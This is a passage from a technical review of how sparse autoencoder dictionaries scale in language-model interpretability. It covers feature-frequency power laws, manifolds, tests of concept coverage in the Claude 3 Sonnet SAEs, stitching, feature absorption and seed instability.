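With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, F grows as N^0.7, so a dictionary with 100 times as many latents finds about 25 times as many features. The formula gives about 7,500 features for a million latents and 190,000 for 100 million. The most common feature alone takes about a third of the latents in both cases. The two totals, but not the growth rate, depend on the assumption that the last feature found gets exactly one latent.

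| a | Latents needed to halve the loss, discrete features | Features found with 100 times the latents, manifolds with b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 20,000 times as many | 92 times as many |
| 0.34 | 8 times as many | 37 times as many |
| 0.5 | 4 times as many | 25 times as many |
| 1 | 2 times as many | 11 times as many |

When a is large, common features account for most of the loss. This is helpful if features are discrete but a problem if they are manifolds, because the SAE can then reduce the loss more by refining common manifolds than by learning rare features.

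A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues ran a numerical simulation with a = 0.5 in which the most frequent feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete. With b far below a, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

This result can be checked by hand. Set the frequency of the manifold to 1. When it has n latents, one more saves b n^−(1+b), while a latent for the discrete feature at rank F saves F^−1.5. The two are equal when

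F = (n^(1+b) / b)^(2/3)

For b = 0.05 and n = 97 million, this gives about 2.9 million. By the same formula, discrete features take up 35% of the latents in a dictionary of 10,000, 11% in a dictionary of a million and 3% in a dictionary of 100 million. A small dictionary could therefore seem to work well even if a much larger one, trained on the same activations, would waste most of its latents.

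### Circles and spheres

The value of b depends on the shape of the manifold. Michaud and colleagues started by training ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty to reconstruct points on a circle of radius 1. As they added latents, each one fired on a shorter arc, and together the latents tiled the circle. The loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents.

Four latents are enough to reconstruct points in two dimensions accurately, one for each direction along each axis. Adding more helps by reducing the sparsity penalty. A point halfway between two perpendicular latents needs a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total, whereas a latent that points straight at it needs only 1. If the latents are evenly spaced and the reconstruction is exact, the average total strength is 1.27 with 4 latents, 1.05 with 8 and 1.006 with 24. The excess over 1 falls as 1/n², so adding latents to a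 circle soon brings little further benefit.

Spheres in more dimensions take far more latents to cover. On hollow spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent b of roughly 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents, and the loss had not levelled off at 10,000. It must level off eventually, because a point at distance 1 from the center adds nearly λ to the loss even when a latent points straight at it. With λ = 0.1 and 8 dimensions, the loss is about 0.21 for 16 latents along the axes and can't fall below 0.0975. At an exponent of 0.05, falling that far would take about 6 million times as many latents, so the power law could hold up to widths beyond any published dictionary.

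All points on a hollow sphere are the same distance from zero, so the feature always has the same intensity. Real features probably vary in intensity. Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that in a linear representation, scaling a feature's vector up or down should change its intensity but not its meaning. Each point on a manifold then belongs to a ray that starts at zero. "Tuesday" would have one direction, and the distance along it would show how strongly the model represents Tuesday.

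When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the tiling stopped early. In both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They think this is probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause pathological scaling.

A likely reason is that these encoders use a fixed threshold. Take a latent that fires when the activation's inner product with its direction exceeds 0.9. It fires within 26 degrees of its direction for points at distance 1 from the origin, within 63 degrees at distance 2, and never at distance 0.5. No single threshold can pick out the same narrow arc at every distance. A TopK encoder compares latents with one another, so doubling the activation leaves their order nearly unchanged. The result may therefore not hold for TopK SAEs.

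*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) used TopK SAEs on 150 synthetic manifolds that varied in dimension and curvature. Among the manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature alone 9%. Curvature mattered more for the error that remained at the largest width, 4,096 latents. These results support the idea that geometry determines the exponent, though a single set of synthetic manifolds can't show what the exponent is inside a language model.

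### Which regime real dictionaries are in

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs scale pathologically, because they don't know how often the true features occur or what shapes the manifolds have. They try to estimate a from how often latents fire in a few Gemma Scope SAEs. Plotted against rank on logarithmic axes, frequency falls with a slope of −0.74 in an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with 32,000, measured between ranks 100 and 10,000. They conclude that a would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature.

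That conclusion doesn't seem to follow from their formula. If pᵢ is proportional to i^−(1+a), the slope is −(1 + a), so values of a between 0.5 and 0.7 would produce slopes between −1.5 and −1.7. The measured slopes correspond to a = −0.26 and a = −0.43. The estimate appears to be based on a slope of −a.

The model fails when a is negative, because the frequencies of the rarer features then have an infinite sum unless the list ends or the slope becomes steeper. The slopes do show that firing frequency falls quite slowly over this range. A latent at 100 times the rank fires 14 to 30 times less often, compared with 1,000 times less often at a = 0.5.

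The slow decline can't continue through a very long list of features. If the slope of −0.57 continued to a billion features, an average token would have about 85 times as many active features as it does with 32,000. An SAE with 100 active latents per token would then capture only a small part of about 8,500 active features, far too many to read from an activation of a few thousand numbers. A power law with a = 0.5 can't start at the first rank either, because an average token would then have only 2.6 active features, even if the most common feature were active on every token.

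A curve that starts with a shallow slope and becomes steeper among rare features would avoid both problems. The exponent a describes the steep part, which the measured range may not reach. The measured slopes therefore don't show that a is larger than b, the condition for pathological scaling.

The reconstruction loss also can't show which regime applies. It falls as N^−a in one and N^−b in the other, so a measured exponent gives the smaller of a and b without showing which it is. For GPT-4, Zaher and colleagues cite a value of 0.181. If that is a, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. If it is b and a is 0.5, 100 times as many latents find only about 38 times as many features.

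Zaher and colleagues also fitted exponents at every layer of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. Activation geometry predicted the exponents better than layer depth did, even for blocks of layers left out of the fit. This makes it harder to treat features as purely discrete. But a layer with many rare discrete features might also appear to have a complicated geometry, so the correlation doesn't prove that manifolds are using up the latents.

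The latents themselves give more direct evidence. If thousands of latents tile a circle or another simple shape, neighboring ones must point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for such pairs in Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means that two directions are identical. They examined one dictionary of 262,000 latents more closely and found that the nearest neighbor of every such latent was dead on a sample of over 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents fired on single digits or letters.

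This makes large-scale tiling of very simple manifolds unlikely in those SAEs, but the test could miss manifolds with more dimensions. If 10,000 latents point in random directions on a sphere in 8 dimensions, each is typically about 20 degrees from its nearest neighbor, a cosine similarity of only 0.94. In the experiments, spheres of about that size absorbed thousands of latents.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, started from known manifolds instead. They examined how the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures, colors, days of the week and other continuous concepts. They trained five kinds of SAE on its activations and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct each manifold. Reconstruction kept improving well after there were more latents than dimensions in the space containing the manifold. For years, most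 SAEs had some latents that fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

Real SAEs therefore use more latents to cover a manifold than the minimum needed, which weakens the reassuring result from spheres with varying intensity. Bhalla and colleagues call this "dilution", because the latents are partly redundant and don't tile the manifold cleanly. They also found that similarity between decoder directions didn't reveal which latents belonged to the same manifold, but that joint firing patterns were a much better guide. But their SAEs were only 8 or 16 times as wide as the activations. To estimate b, researchers would have to track the same manifolds across much wider dictionaries.

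Even with good estimates of a and b, the model's assumptions would still be a problem. It assumes that features lie in perpendicular subspaces, which would limit Gemma 2 2B to 2,304 features because its activations have 2,304 entries. Every Gemma Scope SAE discussed here has more latents than that. If features overlap, the loss no longer splits into separate terms. For example, when two missing features of strength 1 have directions with an inner product of 0.3, the squared error on a token that contains both is 2.6 instead of 2. The value of adding a latent for one feature therefore depends on whether the other feature already has a latent.

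The assumption that each latent belongs to one feature fails too. A latent may represent a combination of features that often occur together. In feature absorption, a latent for a specific feature also partly represents a more general one. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge these violations but keep the assumption so that the problem stays solvable. Both effects can also change how often latents fire, so even a correctly fitted slope of latent frequencies might not give the exponent for the features.

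## Which concepts have a latent in trained dictionaries

One way to find out which concepts a dictionary is missing is to choose concepts that the language model can clearly use, such as the boroughs of London, and look for a latent for each one. This test is more direct than measuring firing frequencies or loss curves, which only describe the dictionary as a whole. The best-known results of this kind come from the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

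### Three dictionaries and a test of coverage

The three SAEs decompose the residual stream halfway through the model, where the team expected to find abstract features. The SAEs differed greatly in how many latents were dead on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

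The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has only about 11 times as many alive latents. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce the number of dead latents.

Scaling Monosemanticity tested whether a concept had a latent by giving the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recording which latents fired on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each of the five most strongly firing latents responds to. A human rater judged whether an explanation named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the latent. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count, but one that said "especially" Feynman just barely did.

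This test considers only five of the active latents, so it can miss one that is specific to the concept but fires weakly. It can also miss a good match if the latent's explanation is poor. A concept can pass with a latent that covers only part of it, and a single prompt can't show whether the latent fires every time the concept comes up.

Turner, Jermyn and Batson studied that last problem in Anthropic's July 2024 updates, a collection of informal research notes. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 snippets of text, then checked whether the concept's latent fired on the relevant ones. They concluded that the loose labels did not describe the latents perfectly, and found some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic. They couldn't run the test for the Golden Gate Bridge because about 20 million tokens of text contained too few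 mentions of it. Checking a latent for a much rarer concept would take far more text.

### Boroughs, elements, cities, animals and foods

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and it could name tens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of 32, in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents. The model can therefore use concepts that have no latent of their own even in that dictionary. They gave no frequencies for the borough names, so it is unclear whether the missing boroughs are the rarely mentioned ones.

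They studied frequency in four other categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In each category they chose 100 to 200 concepts, preferring single-word names with few other meanings, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had a latent, and those that appeared rarely or never did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed to have a latent was similar in all four categories.

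For each dictionary, a concept's chance of having a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one over the number of alive latents. That is about once in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and once in 12 million for the largest. When the team multiplied the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the three dictionaries' curves of chance against frequency nearly coincided. They formed a smooth S-shape on a logarithmic axis, so the chance rises gradually with frequency, and some concepts below the 50% threshold still have a latent.

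Templeton and colleagues speculated that this pattern is connected to Zipf's law, under which the item at rank n is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. Zipf's law is the case a = 0 in the frequency model, where a dictionary that extends ten times as far down the list includes features ten times rarer. With a = 0.5 and discrete features, the threshold would have fallen about 39-fold between the smallest and largest dictionaries instead of about 11-fold, and the rescaled curves would be more than a factor of 3 apart.

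But feature manifolds can produce the same threshold. When most new latents go to manifolds, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as N^−(1+b), whatever the value of a. With b = 0.05, this is almost indistinguishable from 1/N over the range of these three dictionaries. A dictionary could follow the observed rule for individual concepts while using most of its latents for manifolds, so we can use the rule to estimate how rare a concept can be and still get a latent, but not how many different concepts the alive latents represent.

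### Frequency in the SAE's data and in the model's data

Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to the one used for Claude 3 Sonnet, so a concept that is rare in one is usually rare in the other. If a concept has no latent, it could have been too rare for the SAE to learn one. It could also have been too rare for the language model to form a feature, in which case no dictionary would find one. The boroughs are better evidence for the first explanation than the elements are, because the team confirmed that the model could name every borough.

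One way to separate the two explanations is to change the SAE's training data and leave the model alone, as Bricken, Marcus and colleagues did in Anthropic's September 2024 updates. Even the dictionary with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet had few specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. The researchers then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training data. After that, the latent that mattered most for predicting harmful biology prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another important one concerned the spread of viral particles. The model was the same in both cases, so the SAE's data must have made the difference. The note describes only a few latents and gives no count, so it doesn't show how far the threshold moved.

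Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, ran a similar comparison on the open-weight model Gemma 2B. They started from an SAE with 16,384 latents and continued training it on either general web text or 13.9 million tokens of that text selected for their similarity to a small physics sample. For each token in a set of physics papers, they checked whether any latent had it among the ten output tokens it promoted most. The SAE trained on the selected text covered a much higher proportion of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms, with the same number of latents. Tokens are only a rough substitute for concepts, and this measure is based on what a latent makes the model more likely to write, not on what it detects. Still, both experiments suggest that a concept's frequency in the SAE's training data at least partly explains whether it gets a latent.

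The number of latents needed to find a rare concept therefore depends on how common the concept is in the SAE's training data. The threshold rule suggests that if researchers make the concept 100 times more common, a dictionary with about a hundredth as many alive latents could have a latent for it. This works for a chosen topic but not for all topics at once, because increasing one topic's share of the data reduces the others'. Someone also has to think of the topic beforehand.

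The SAEs' training data contained no images and no conversations in the format Anthropic uses to train Claude as an assistant. Some latents still worked on both, but features that mainly matter in such conversations may have been rare in the training data even if they are common when people use the model. Word frequencies in ordinary text would not reveal this mismatch.

The word counts are also inaccurate. Templeton and colleagues searched for each name with a space before and after it. For "lead", this also counts the verb, which makes the element look too common. The search misses names followed by a comma or full stop, as well as descriptions and names in other languages, which matter because many of the latents respond to a concept in several languages. If the search finds only half of the relevant mentions, the true threshold is twice the measured one.

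*LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing entities in a model's training text, shows how large such errors can be. Some searches for exact names found fewer than 10 documents for very common entities and none for moderately common ones. Searching for alternative names as well found more text, but much of the extra text was probably noise from ambiguous names. Moderately common and rare entities made up 99.7% of the entities in the corpus, so a coverage test has to rely mainly on the names that are hardest to count.

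If the errors are similar at all frequencies, they move the threshold by the same factor for every dictionary, so the threshold would still be inversely proportional to the number of alive latents. But its closeness to one over that number could be a coincidence. If the errors are larger for rare names, the slope could be wrong too.

### Newer tests of coverage

Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the threshold test on an open-weight model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses Llama 3.1 8B to re-examine Anthropic's claims that SAEs produce interpretable latents and that these latents can steer a model. Such a study can show that individual latents are less reliable than their labels suggest, which matters when a label counts as a match, but it doesn't measure what share of concepts have a latent.

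Synthetic data allows a more complete test, because the experimenter knows every feature in advance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports experiments with 3,200 features. In the more realistic setting, where a few features were common and many were rare, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. A TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and a design with nested dictionaries recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

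The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained a similar amount of variance, at least 65%, so they could have found only a small share of the features. The synthetic percentages can't be transferred to a language model, though, because they depend on the frequencies and strengths that the experimenters chose. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, likewise says that the results of another experiment, which used 128 synthetic features, are not evidence about how well SAEs recover rare features of language.

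A wider dictionary can match concepts better by chance, because a larger set of random latents is more likely to contain one that happens to fit. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to concepts that people had labeled in photographs, and found that the score of an untrained SAE rose steadily as its width grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. Once this baseline was subtracted, some designs no longer improved with width. The advantage of one BatchTopK SAE over the baseline peaked at 512 latents and then declined.

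Templeton and colleagues' test is less vulnerable to chance matches because it considers five latents at every width and requires an explanation to name the concept. Their finding that wider dictionaries cover rarer concepts is therefore probably not due to chance alone. The image study also found one case of this frequency effect. Very few of the bird photographs showed purple underparts, and the SAE learned no dedicated latent for them.

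### From 12 million latents to a billion

If the threshold rule continues to hold, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. Templeton and colleagues made this extrapolation. A billion is about 85 times the number of alive latents in their largest dictionary, and they tested the rule over only an 11-fold range. If 35% of the latents were alive, as in their largest dictionary, the dictionary would need about 2.9 billion in total. The share of alive latents fell each time they widened the dictionary, so without better training the total could be higher.

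A billion may also be too low, because a working latent for a rare concept can look dead if the concept doesn't occur in the sample of 10 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of being absent from the sample. This hardly affects the smallest dictionary, whose threshold concepts occur about ten times in the sample, but the count for the largest dictionary may leave out some latents that detect rare concepts. The threshold would then fall more slowly than one over the true number of working latents, and a dictionary would need more of them than the rule predicts to detect concepts of a given rarity.

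More latents would also require more training data. If each feature must appear in the training data some fixed number of times for an SAE to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues assume, the threshold rule implies that a billion latents would require about 85 times as much data.

Chris Olah's argument about San Francisco coffee shops, in Anthropic's July 2024 updates, leads to a similar number. Multiplying 13 million latents by a hundred small places per neighborhood gives 1.3 billion. Olah gave people as another example, since Claude could identify him but the researchers were far from finding a latent for him. He suggested there may also be features for single memorized passages, which could be extremely rare and very numerous. He thought features rarer than some level might be impossible to find without a major advance.

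The multiplication is easier to defend as a claim about frequency than as a claim that every latent has a hundred rarer relatives. A latent for Arabic script, a closing bracket or sad emotions has no equivalent of a neighborhood's hundred coffee shops. If a typical shop appears in text a hundredth as often as its neighborhood, and the neighborhood is near the threshold, then by the threshold rule, finding the shop takes 100 times as many alive latents. But this version depends on the same rule as the extrapolation to a billion, so the agreement between the two numbers adds little confidence.

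Both arguments estimate how large a dictionary must be to have a latent for a very rare concept. They support a figure of hundreds of millions of latents or more only if the language model has separate features for such concepts, which neither argument shows. They also don't estimate how many features the model has. A dictionary might need a billion latents to have one for a concept found once in a billion tokens, even if the model had far fewer features, because feature splitting and manifolds also use up latents. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied, but said they had no estimate of the total.

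### Separate features or combinations

A model can refer to a rare thing by combining common features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could pick out by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State. Buffalo might fit too, so a third feature could be necessary. There are about 166 million ways to choose three features from 1,000 general ones. A model that represents a coffee shop by its type, street and neighborhood doesn't need a feature for that shop.

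In this case the reconstruction can still contain the information, spread over several latents, so the missing latent is not a failure of the dictionary. If a larger dictionary had a latent for the shop, that latent would represent a common combination of latents the smaller dictionary already had. The boroughs without a latent could be examples of this. Researchers could check by training a simple classifier to recognize each missing borough, first from the original activations and then from the reconstruction. The dictionary has kept the information if the classifier works on both, and has lost it if the classifier works only on the activations. Even a loss wouldn't prove that the model uses a single feature for the borough.

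*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related comparison on numerical descriptions of places from satellite data. It counts a class as covered if at least one coordinate distinguishes it from the rest somewhat better than chance. The original coordinates covered 151 of 159 classes, while dictionaries with 1,024 latents covered between 111 and 146. A property that is easy to read from the original data can therefore have no matching latent. This is little direct evidence about language models, but it is a reason not to treat a list of latents as a list of everything present.

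Representing a concept as a combination of latents has its own difficulty, because a person has to recognize the combination from the active latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests the assumption that these latents act as independent parts, so that a small change in meaning changes only a few of them. This held in a toy model with synthetic inputs, but in natural text, the change in the set of active latents didn't match the size of the change in meaning that people would see. The language model may still combine concepts in an orderly way that the SAE fails to capture. But if the active latents don't combine predictably, researchers may not be able to use a dictionary of common features to look up rare concepts, even when the reconstruction contains them.

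### How many things a model can name

Counting the things a model can name is another check on the "hundreds of millions" figure, and it doesn't require a dictionary. For *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about the entities in its answers, and continued for ten rounds. This took 18 days and produced 100 million facts about 6.1 million entities. In samples, web searches verified 85% of the entities that were the subject of a fact, and about 76% of the facts were true.

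That comes to about 5 million verifiable entities, less than half the number of alive latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The comparison is rough because the two models differ and many latents represent things other than named entities. Still, named entities alone would not bring the feature count to hundreds of millions unless the search missed nearly all of them.

This collection certainly missed some entities. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) found that its non-English part, about 9.5% of the total, consists largely of separate clusters with few links back to English. A search that starts from one English name may not reach these clusters well. The collection can also count the same thing more than once, because one thing can have many names. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a later collection that merges such names, has 128 for the United States alone.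 A list made by people would also be incomplete. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports that 36.8% of the entities in the merged collection had no entry in Wikidata, a large public database, though some of these may be the model's inventions.

Facts far outnumber entities, but a separate feature for each fact is largely unnecessary because a model could represent facts by combining features for their parts. The collection expresses its 100 million facts with 6.1 million entities, 381,000 kinds of relation, and values such as dates and numbers. If each of the roughly 75 million true facts did have its own feature, their number would come close to the higher estimates. A model would reach hundreds of millions of features only if it had separate features for a large share of its facts, small local places or memorized passages, and none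 of these tests measures how often that happens.

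## Whether the extra latents are new features

The extra latents in a wider dictionary can represent something a narrower one missed, or split up something it already had. Templeton and colleagues found both in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each more specific. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents about earthquakes, but none of the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seemed related to them.

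If most of the added latents resemble the San Francisco ones, a much wider dictionary may describe nearly the same features in more detail. The number of latents is a better guide to the number of features if most resemble the earthquake ones, but a few examples can't show which case is more common.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model whose activations have 768 entries. They then tested latents one at a time by adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measuring the squared reconstruction error. The error should fall if the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and rise if the smaller SAE already covers that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice.

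The table shows the effect of adding each latent from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE. Similarity is the cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and the closest decoder direction in the smaller SAE.

| Similarity to the closest latent | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Bussmann and Leask call the 657 latents in the first row novel. One of them fires on "make sure". Its closest counterpart in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of only 0.35, fires on words like "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of the 18% difference between the two SAEs. The novel latents make up 43% of the larger SAE, although the post's introduction says about 35%.

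The other 879 latents carry mostly the same information as the smaller SAE. Replacing their counterparts with them usually reduces the number of latents active per token. The division is rough, since nearly a third of these latents also reduced the error when added. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, repeated the method on two Gemma Scope SAEs and set the threshold at 0.4 after exploring the data. Bussmann and Leask report similar results for two SAEs on another small open model, Pythia-410M, but give no counts.

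They also went through the GPT-2 dictionaries from smallest to largest, keeping each latent whose similarity to every latent already kept was below 0.7. The running total of distinct latents was 1,425 at a width of 1,536, 10,485 at 12,288 and about 40,000 at 49,152. Between the last two of these widths, the width grew 4-fold and the total 3.8-fold. Distinct directions were therefore not running out at these widths, but a distinct direction isn't necessarily a new feature.

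### Latents made of other latents

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one could have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one.

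The sparsity penalty favors giving a combination of features its own latent in the larger dictionary, just as it favors extra latents on a circle. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1, then for a blue square, replacing both latents with one that points halfway between them lowers the total strength from 2 to 1.41 without changing the squared error.

Latents for combinations of features can also far outnumber the features themselves. Five attributes with ten values each need 50 latents if every value has its own, but 100,000 if every full combination does. The loss can therefore keep falling after the dictionary has a latent for every feature.

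The similarity threshold doesn't reliably identify combinations. A "blue square" latent has a similarity of 0.71 to both "blue" and "square", so it barely counts as a refinement. A combination of three perpendicular features has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so it counts as novel. Such combinations were probably uncommon among the 657 novel latents, because adding one to a dictionary that already has its parts should increase the error, and only 29 of the 657 increased it. But the count of about 40,000 distinct latents used similarity alone, so it could include many combinations.

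Leask and colleagues looked for combinations directly by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. The GPT-2 SAE's latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Its latent for the Android operating system broke down into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

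The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. This is far more than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction in 768 dimensions. But it isn't strong evidence that the directions are combinations, because ordinary feature splitting would produce a similar figure. If each direction had a similarity of 0.7 to the center of some cluster, one latent per cluster would explain about half the variance.

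The descriptions of the parts are better evidence. Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time. But the four wrong options were random latents, so a rough match in topic would often have been enough.

Even a convincing breakdown doesn't show that GPT-2 lacks a separate feature for Einstein. If the model gives related features similar directions, an Einstein feature would also overlap with "science" and "Germany". As Shi and colleagues note, the meta-SAE only reconstructs decoder weights, and the experiment did not test whether the parts affect what the model does.

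Splitting can also occur when there are no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025) that used synthetic data with two true features, each a cloud of points in 100 dimensions that overlapped the other. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

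### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a related effect in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Their directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Whenever the "short" feature is active, the "starts with S" feature is too.

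| Token | Latents that match the features | Penalty | Latents with absorption | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | "starts with S" | 1 | "starts with S" | 1 |
| "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | 2 | "short" only | 1.41 |

With absorption, the decoder direction of the "short" latent is the sum of the two feature directions, so this latent reconstructs the whole activation by itself. The "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short". The reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption, but the penalty (before multiplying by λ) is lower with absorption.

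Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could be active only if another was, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing when both were active. Absorption therefore doesn't require superposition or a shortage of latents.

The same pattern appears in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. Latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead, and its direction contains a small component for starting with S. Latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally would, which makes up for the small component. Turning off latent 1085 greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". This effect disappeared when the researchers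 removed the starts-with-S component from the latent before turning it off.

They detected absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. According to Shi and colleagues, the average rate reached about 35% and rose with width, but the measurement relied on hand-set thresholds and covered only first-letter spelling. Splitting can be harmless. In one SAE, two latents divide the words starting with L into uppercase and lowercase, but together they still cover the concept, and a person can easily recognize both.

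Absorption makes the latent count harder to interpret even when each added latent represents something new. A latent for "short" may represent a feature that the smaller dictionary missed, but it also takes over some of the cases covered by an older, more general latent. The general latent can keep its label while firing on fewer and fewer of the cases the label describes.

### Repeating the training with another seed

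Training a second SAE of the same width can also produce latents that the first lacked. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed for the starting weights. They paired the latents from two runs and counted a pair as shared if its two encoder vectors and its two decoder vectors each had a similarity of at least 0.7.

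For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. The share was 42% for an SAE with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of the latents in each dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. That is roughly 11,500 latents per run, or over 100,000 in total, more than three times the width of one dictionary. Many of the unmatched latents had good explanations, so an interpretable latent in one run can be missing from another.

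*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) used far more training runs, with 96 TopK SAEs of 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

| SAEs | Latents | Average share with a match in one other run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, L1 penalty (Leask and colleagues) | 3,072 | 94% |
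| GPT-2, TopK (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 16,384 | 75% |
| Pythia 160M, TopK (Paulo and Belrose) | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, TopK (Paulo and Belrose) | 131,000 | 30% |

The rows differ in more than width, and Paulo and Belrose used the strictest matching rule. But when they varied only the width on Pythia, the share still fell as the dictionary grew. The type of SAE matters too. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had fewer than 1% unstable latents, but they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs with similar sparsity. More training helped up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

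These figures provide a baseline for the stitching experiments. If two GPT-2 SAEs with an L1 penalty differ in only 6% of their latents when the seed changes, randomness probably doesn't explain why 43% looked novel when the width doubled. With TopK SAEs on GPT-2, about a quarter of the latents would look novel from a change of seed alone. Comparing two wide TopK dictionaries without repeating the training with different seeds could therefore greatly overstate how many features the wider one added.

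Shared starting weights can cause the opposite error. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in that collection used the same random seed. Agreement between those SAEs, including the two used in Leask and colleagues' second stitching experiment, may therefore partly reflect their common start.

One possible explanation for the unstable latents is that the model has more rare features than the SAE has room for, so each run finds a different selection. About 1,600 latents per run were unstable in the GPT-2 experiment. If each represented a definite feature that a run finds at most 5% of the time, there would have to be at least 32,000 such features, twice the width of the dictionary. Consistent with this explanation, the unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, and many responded to word fragments, which are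 numerous.

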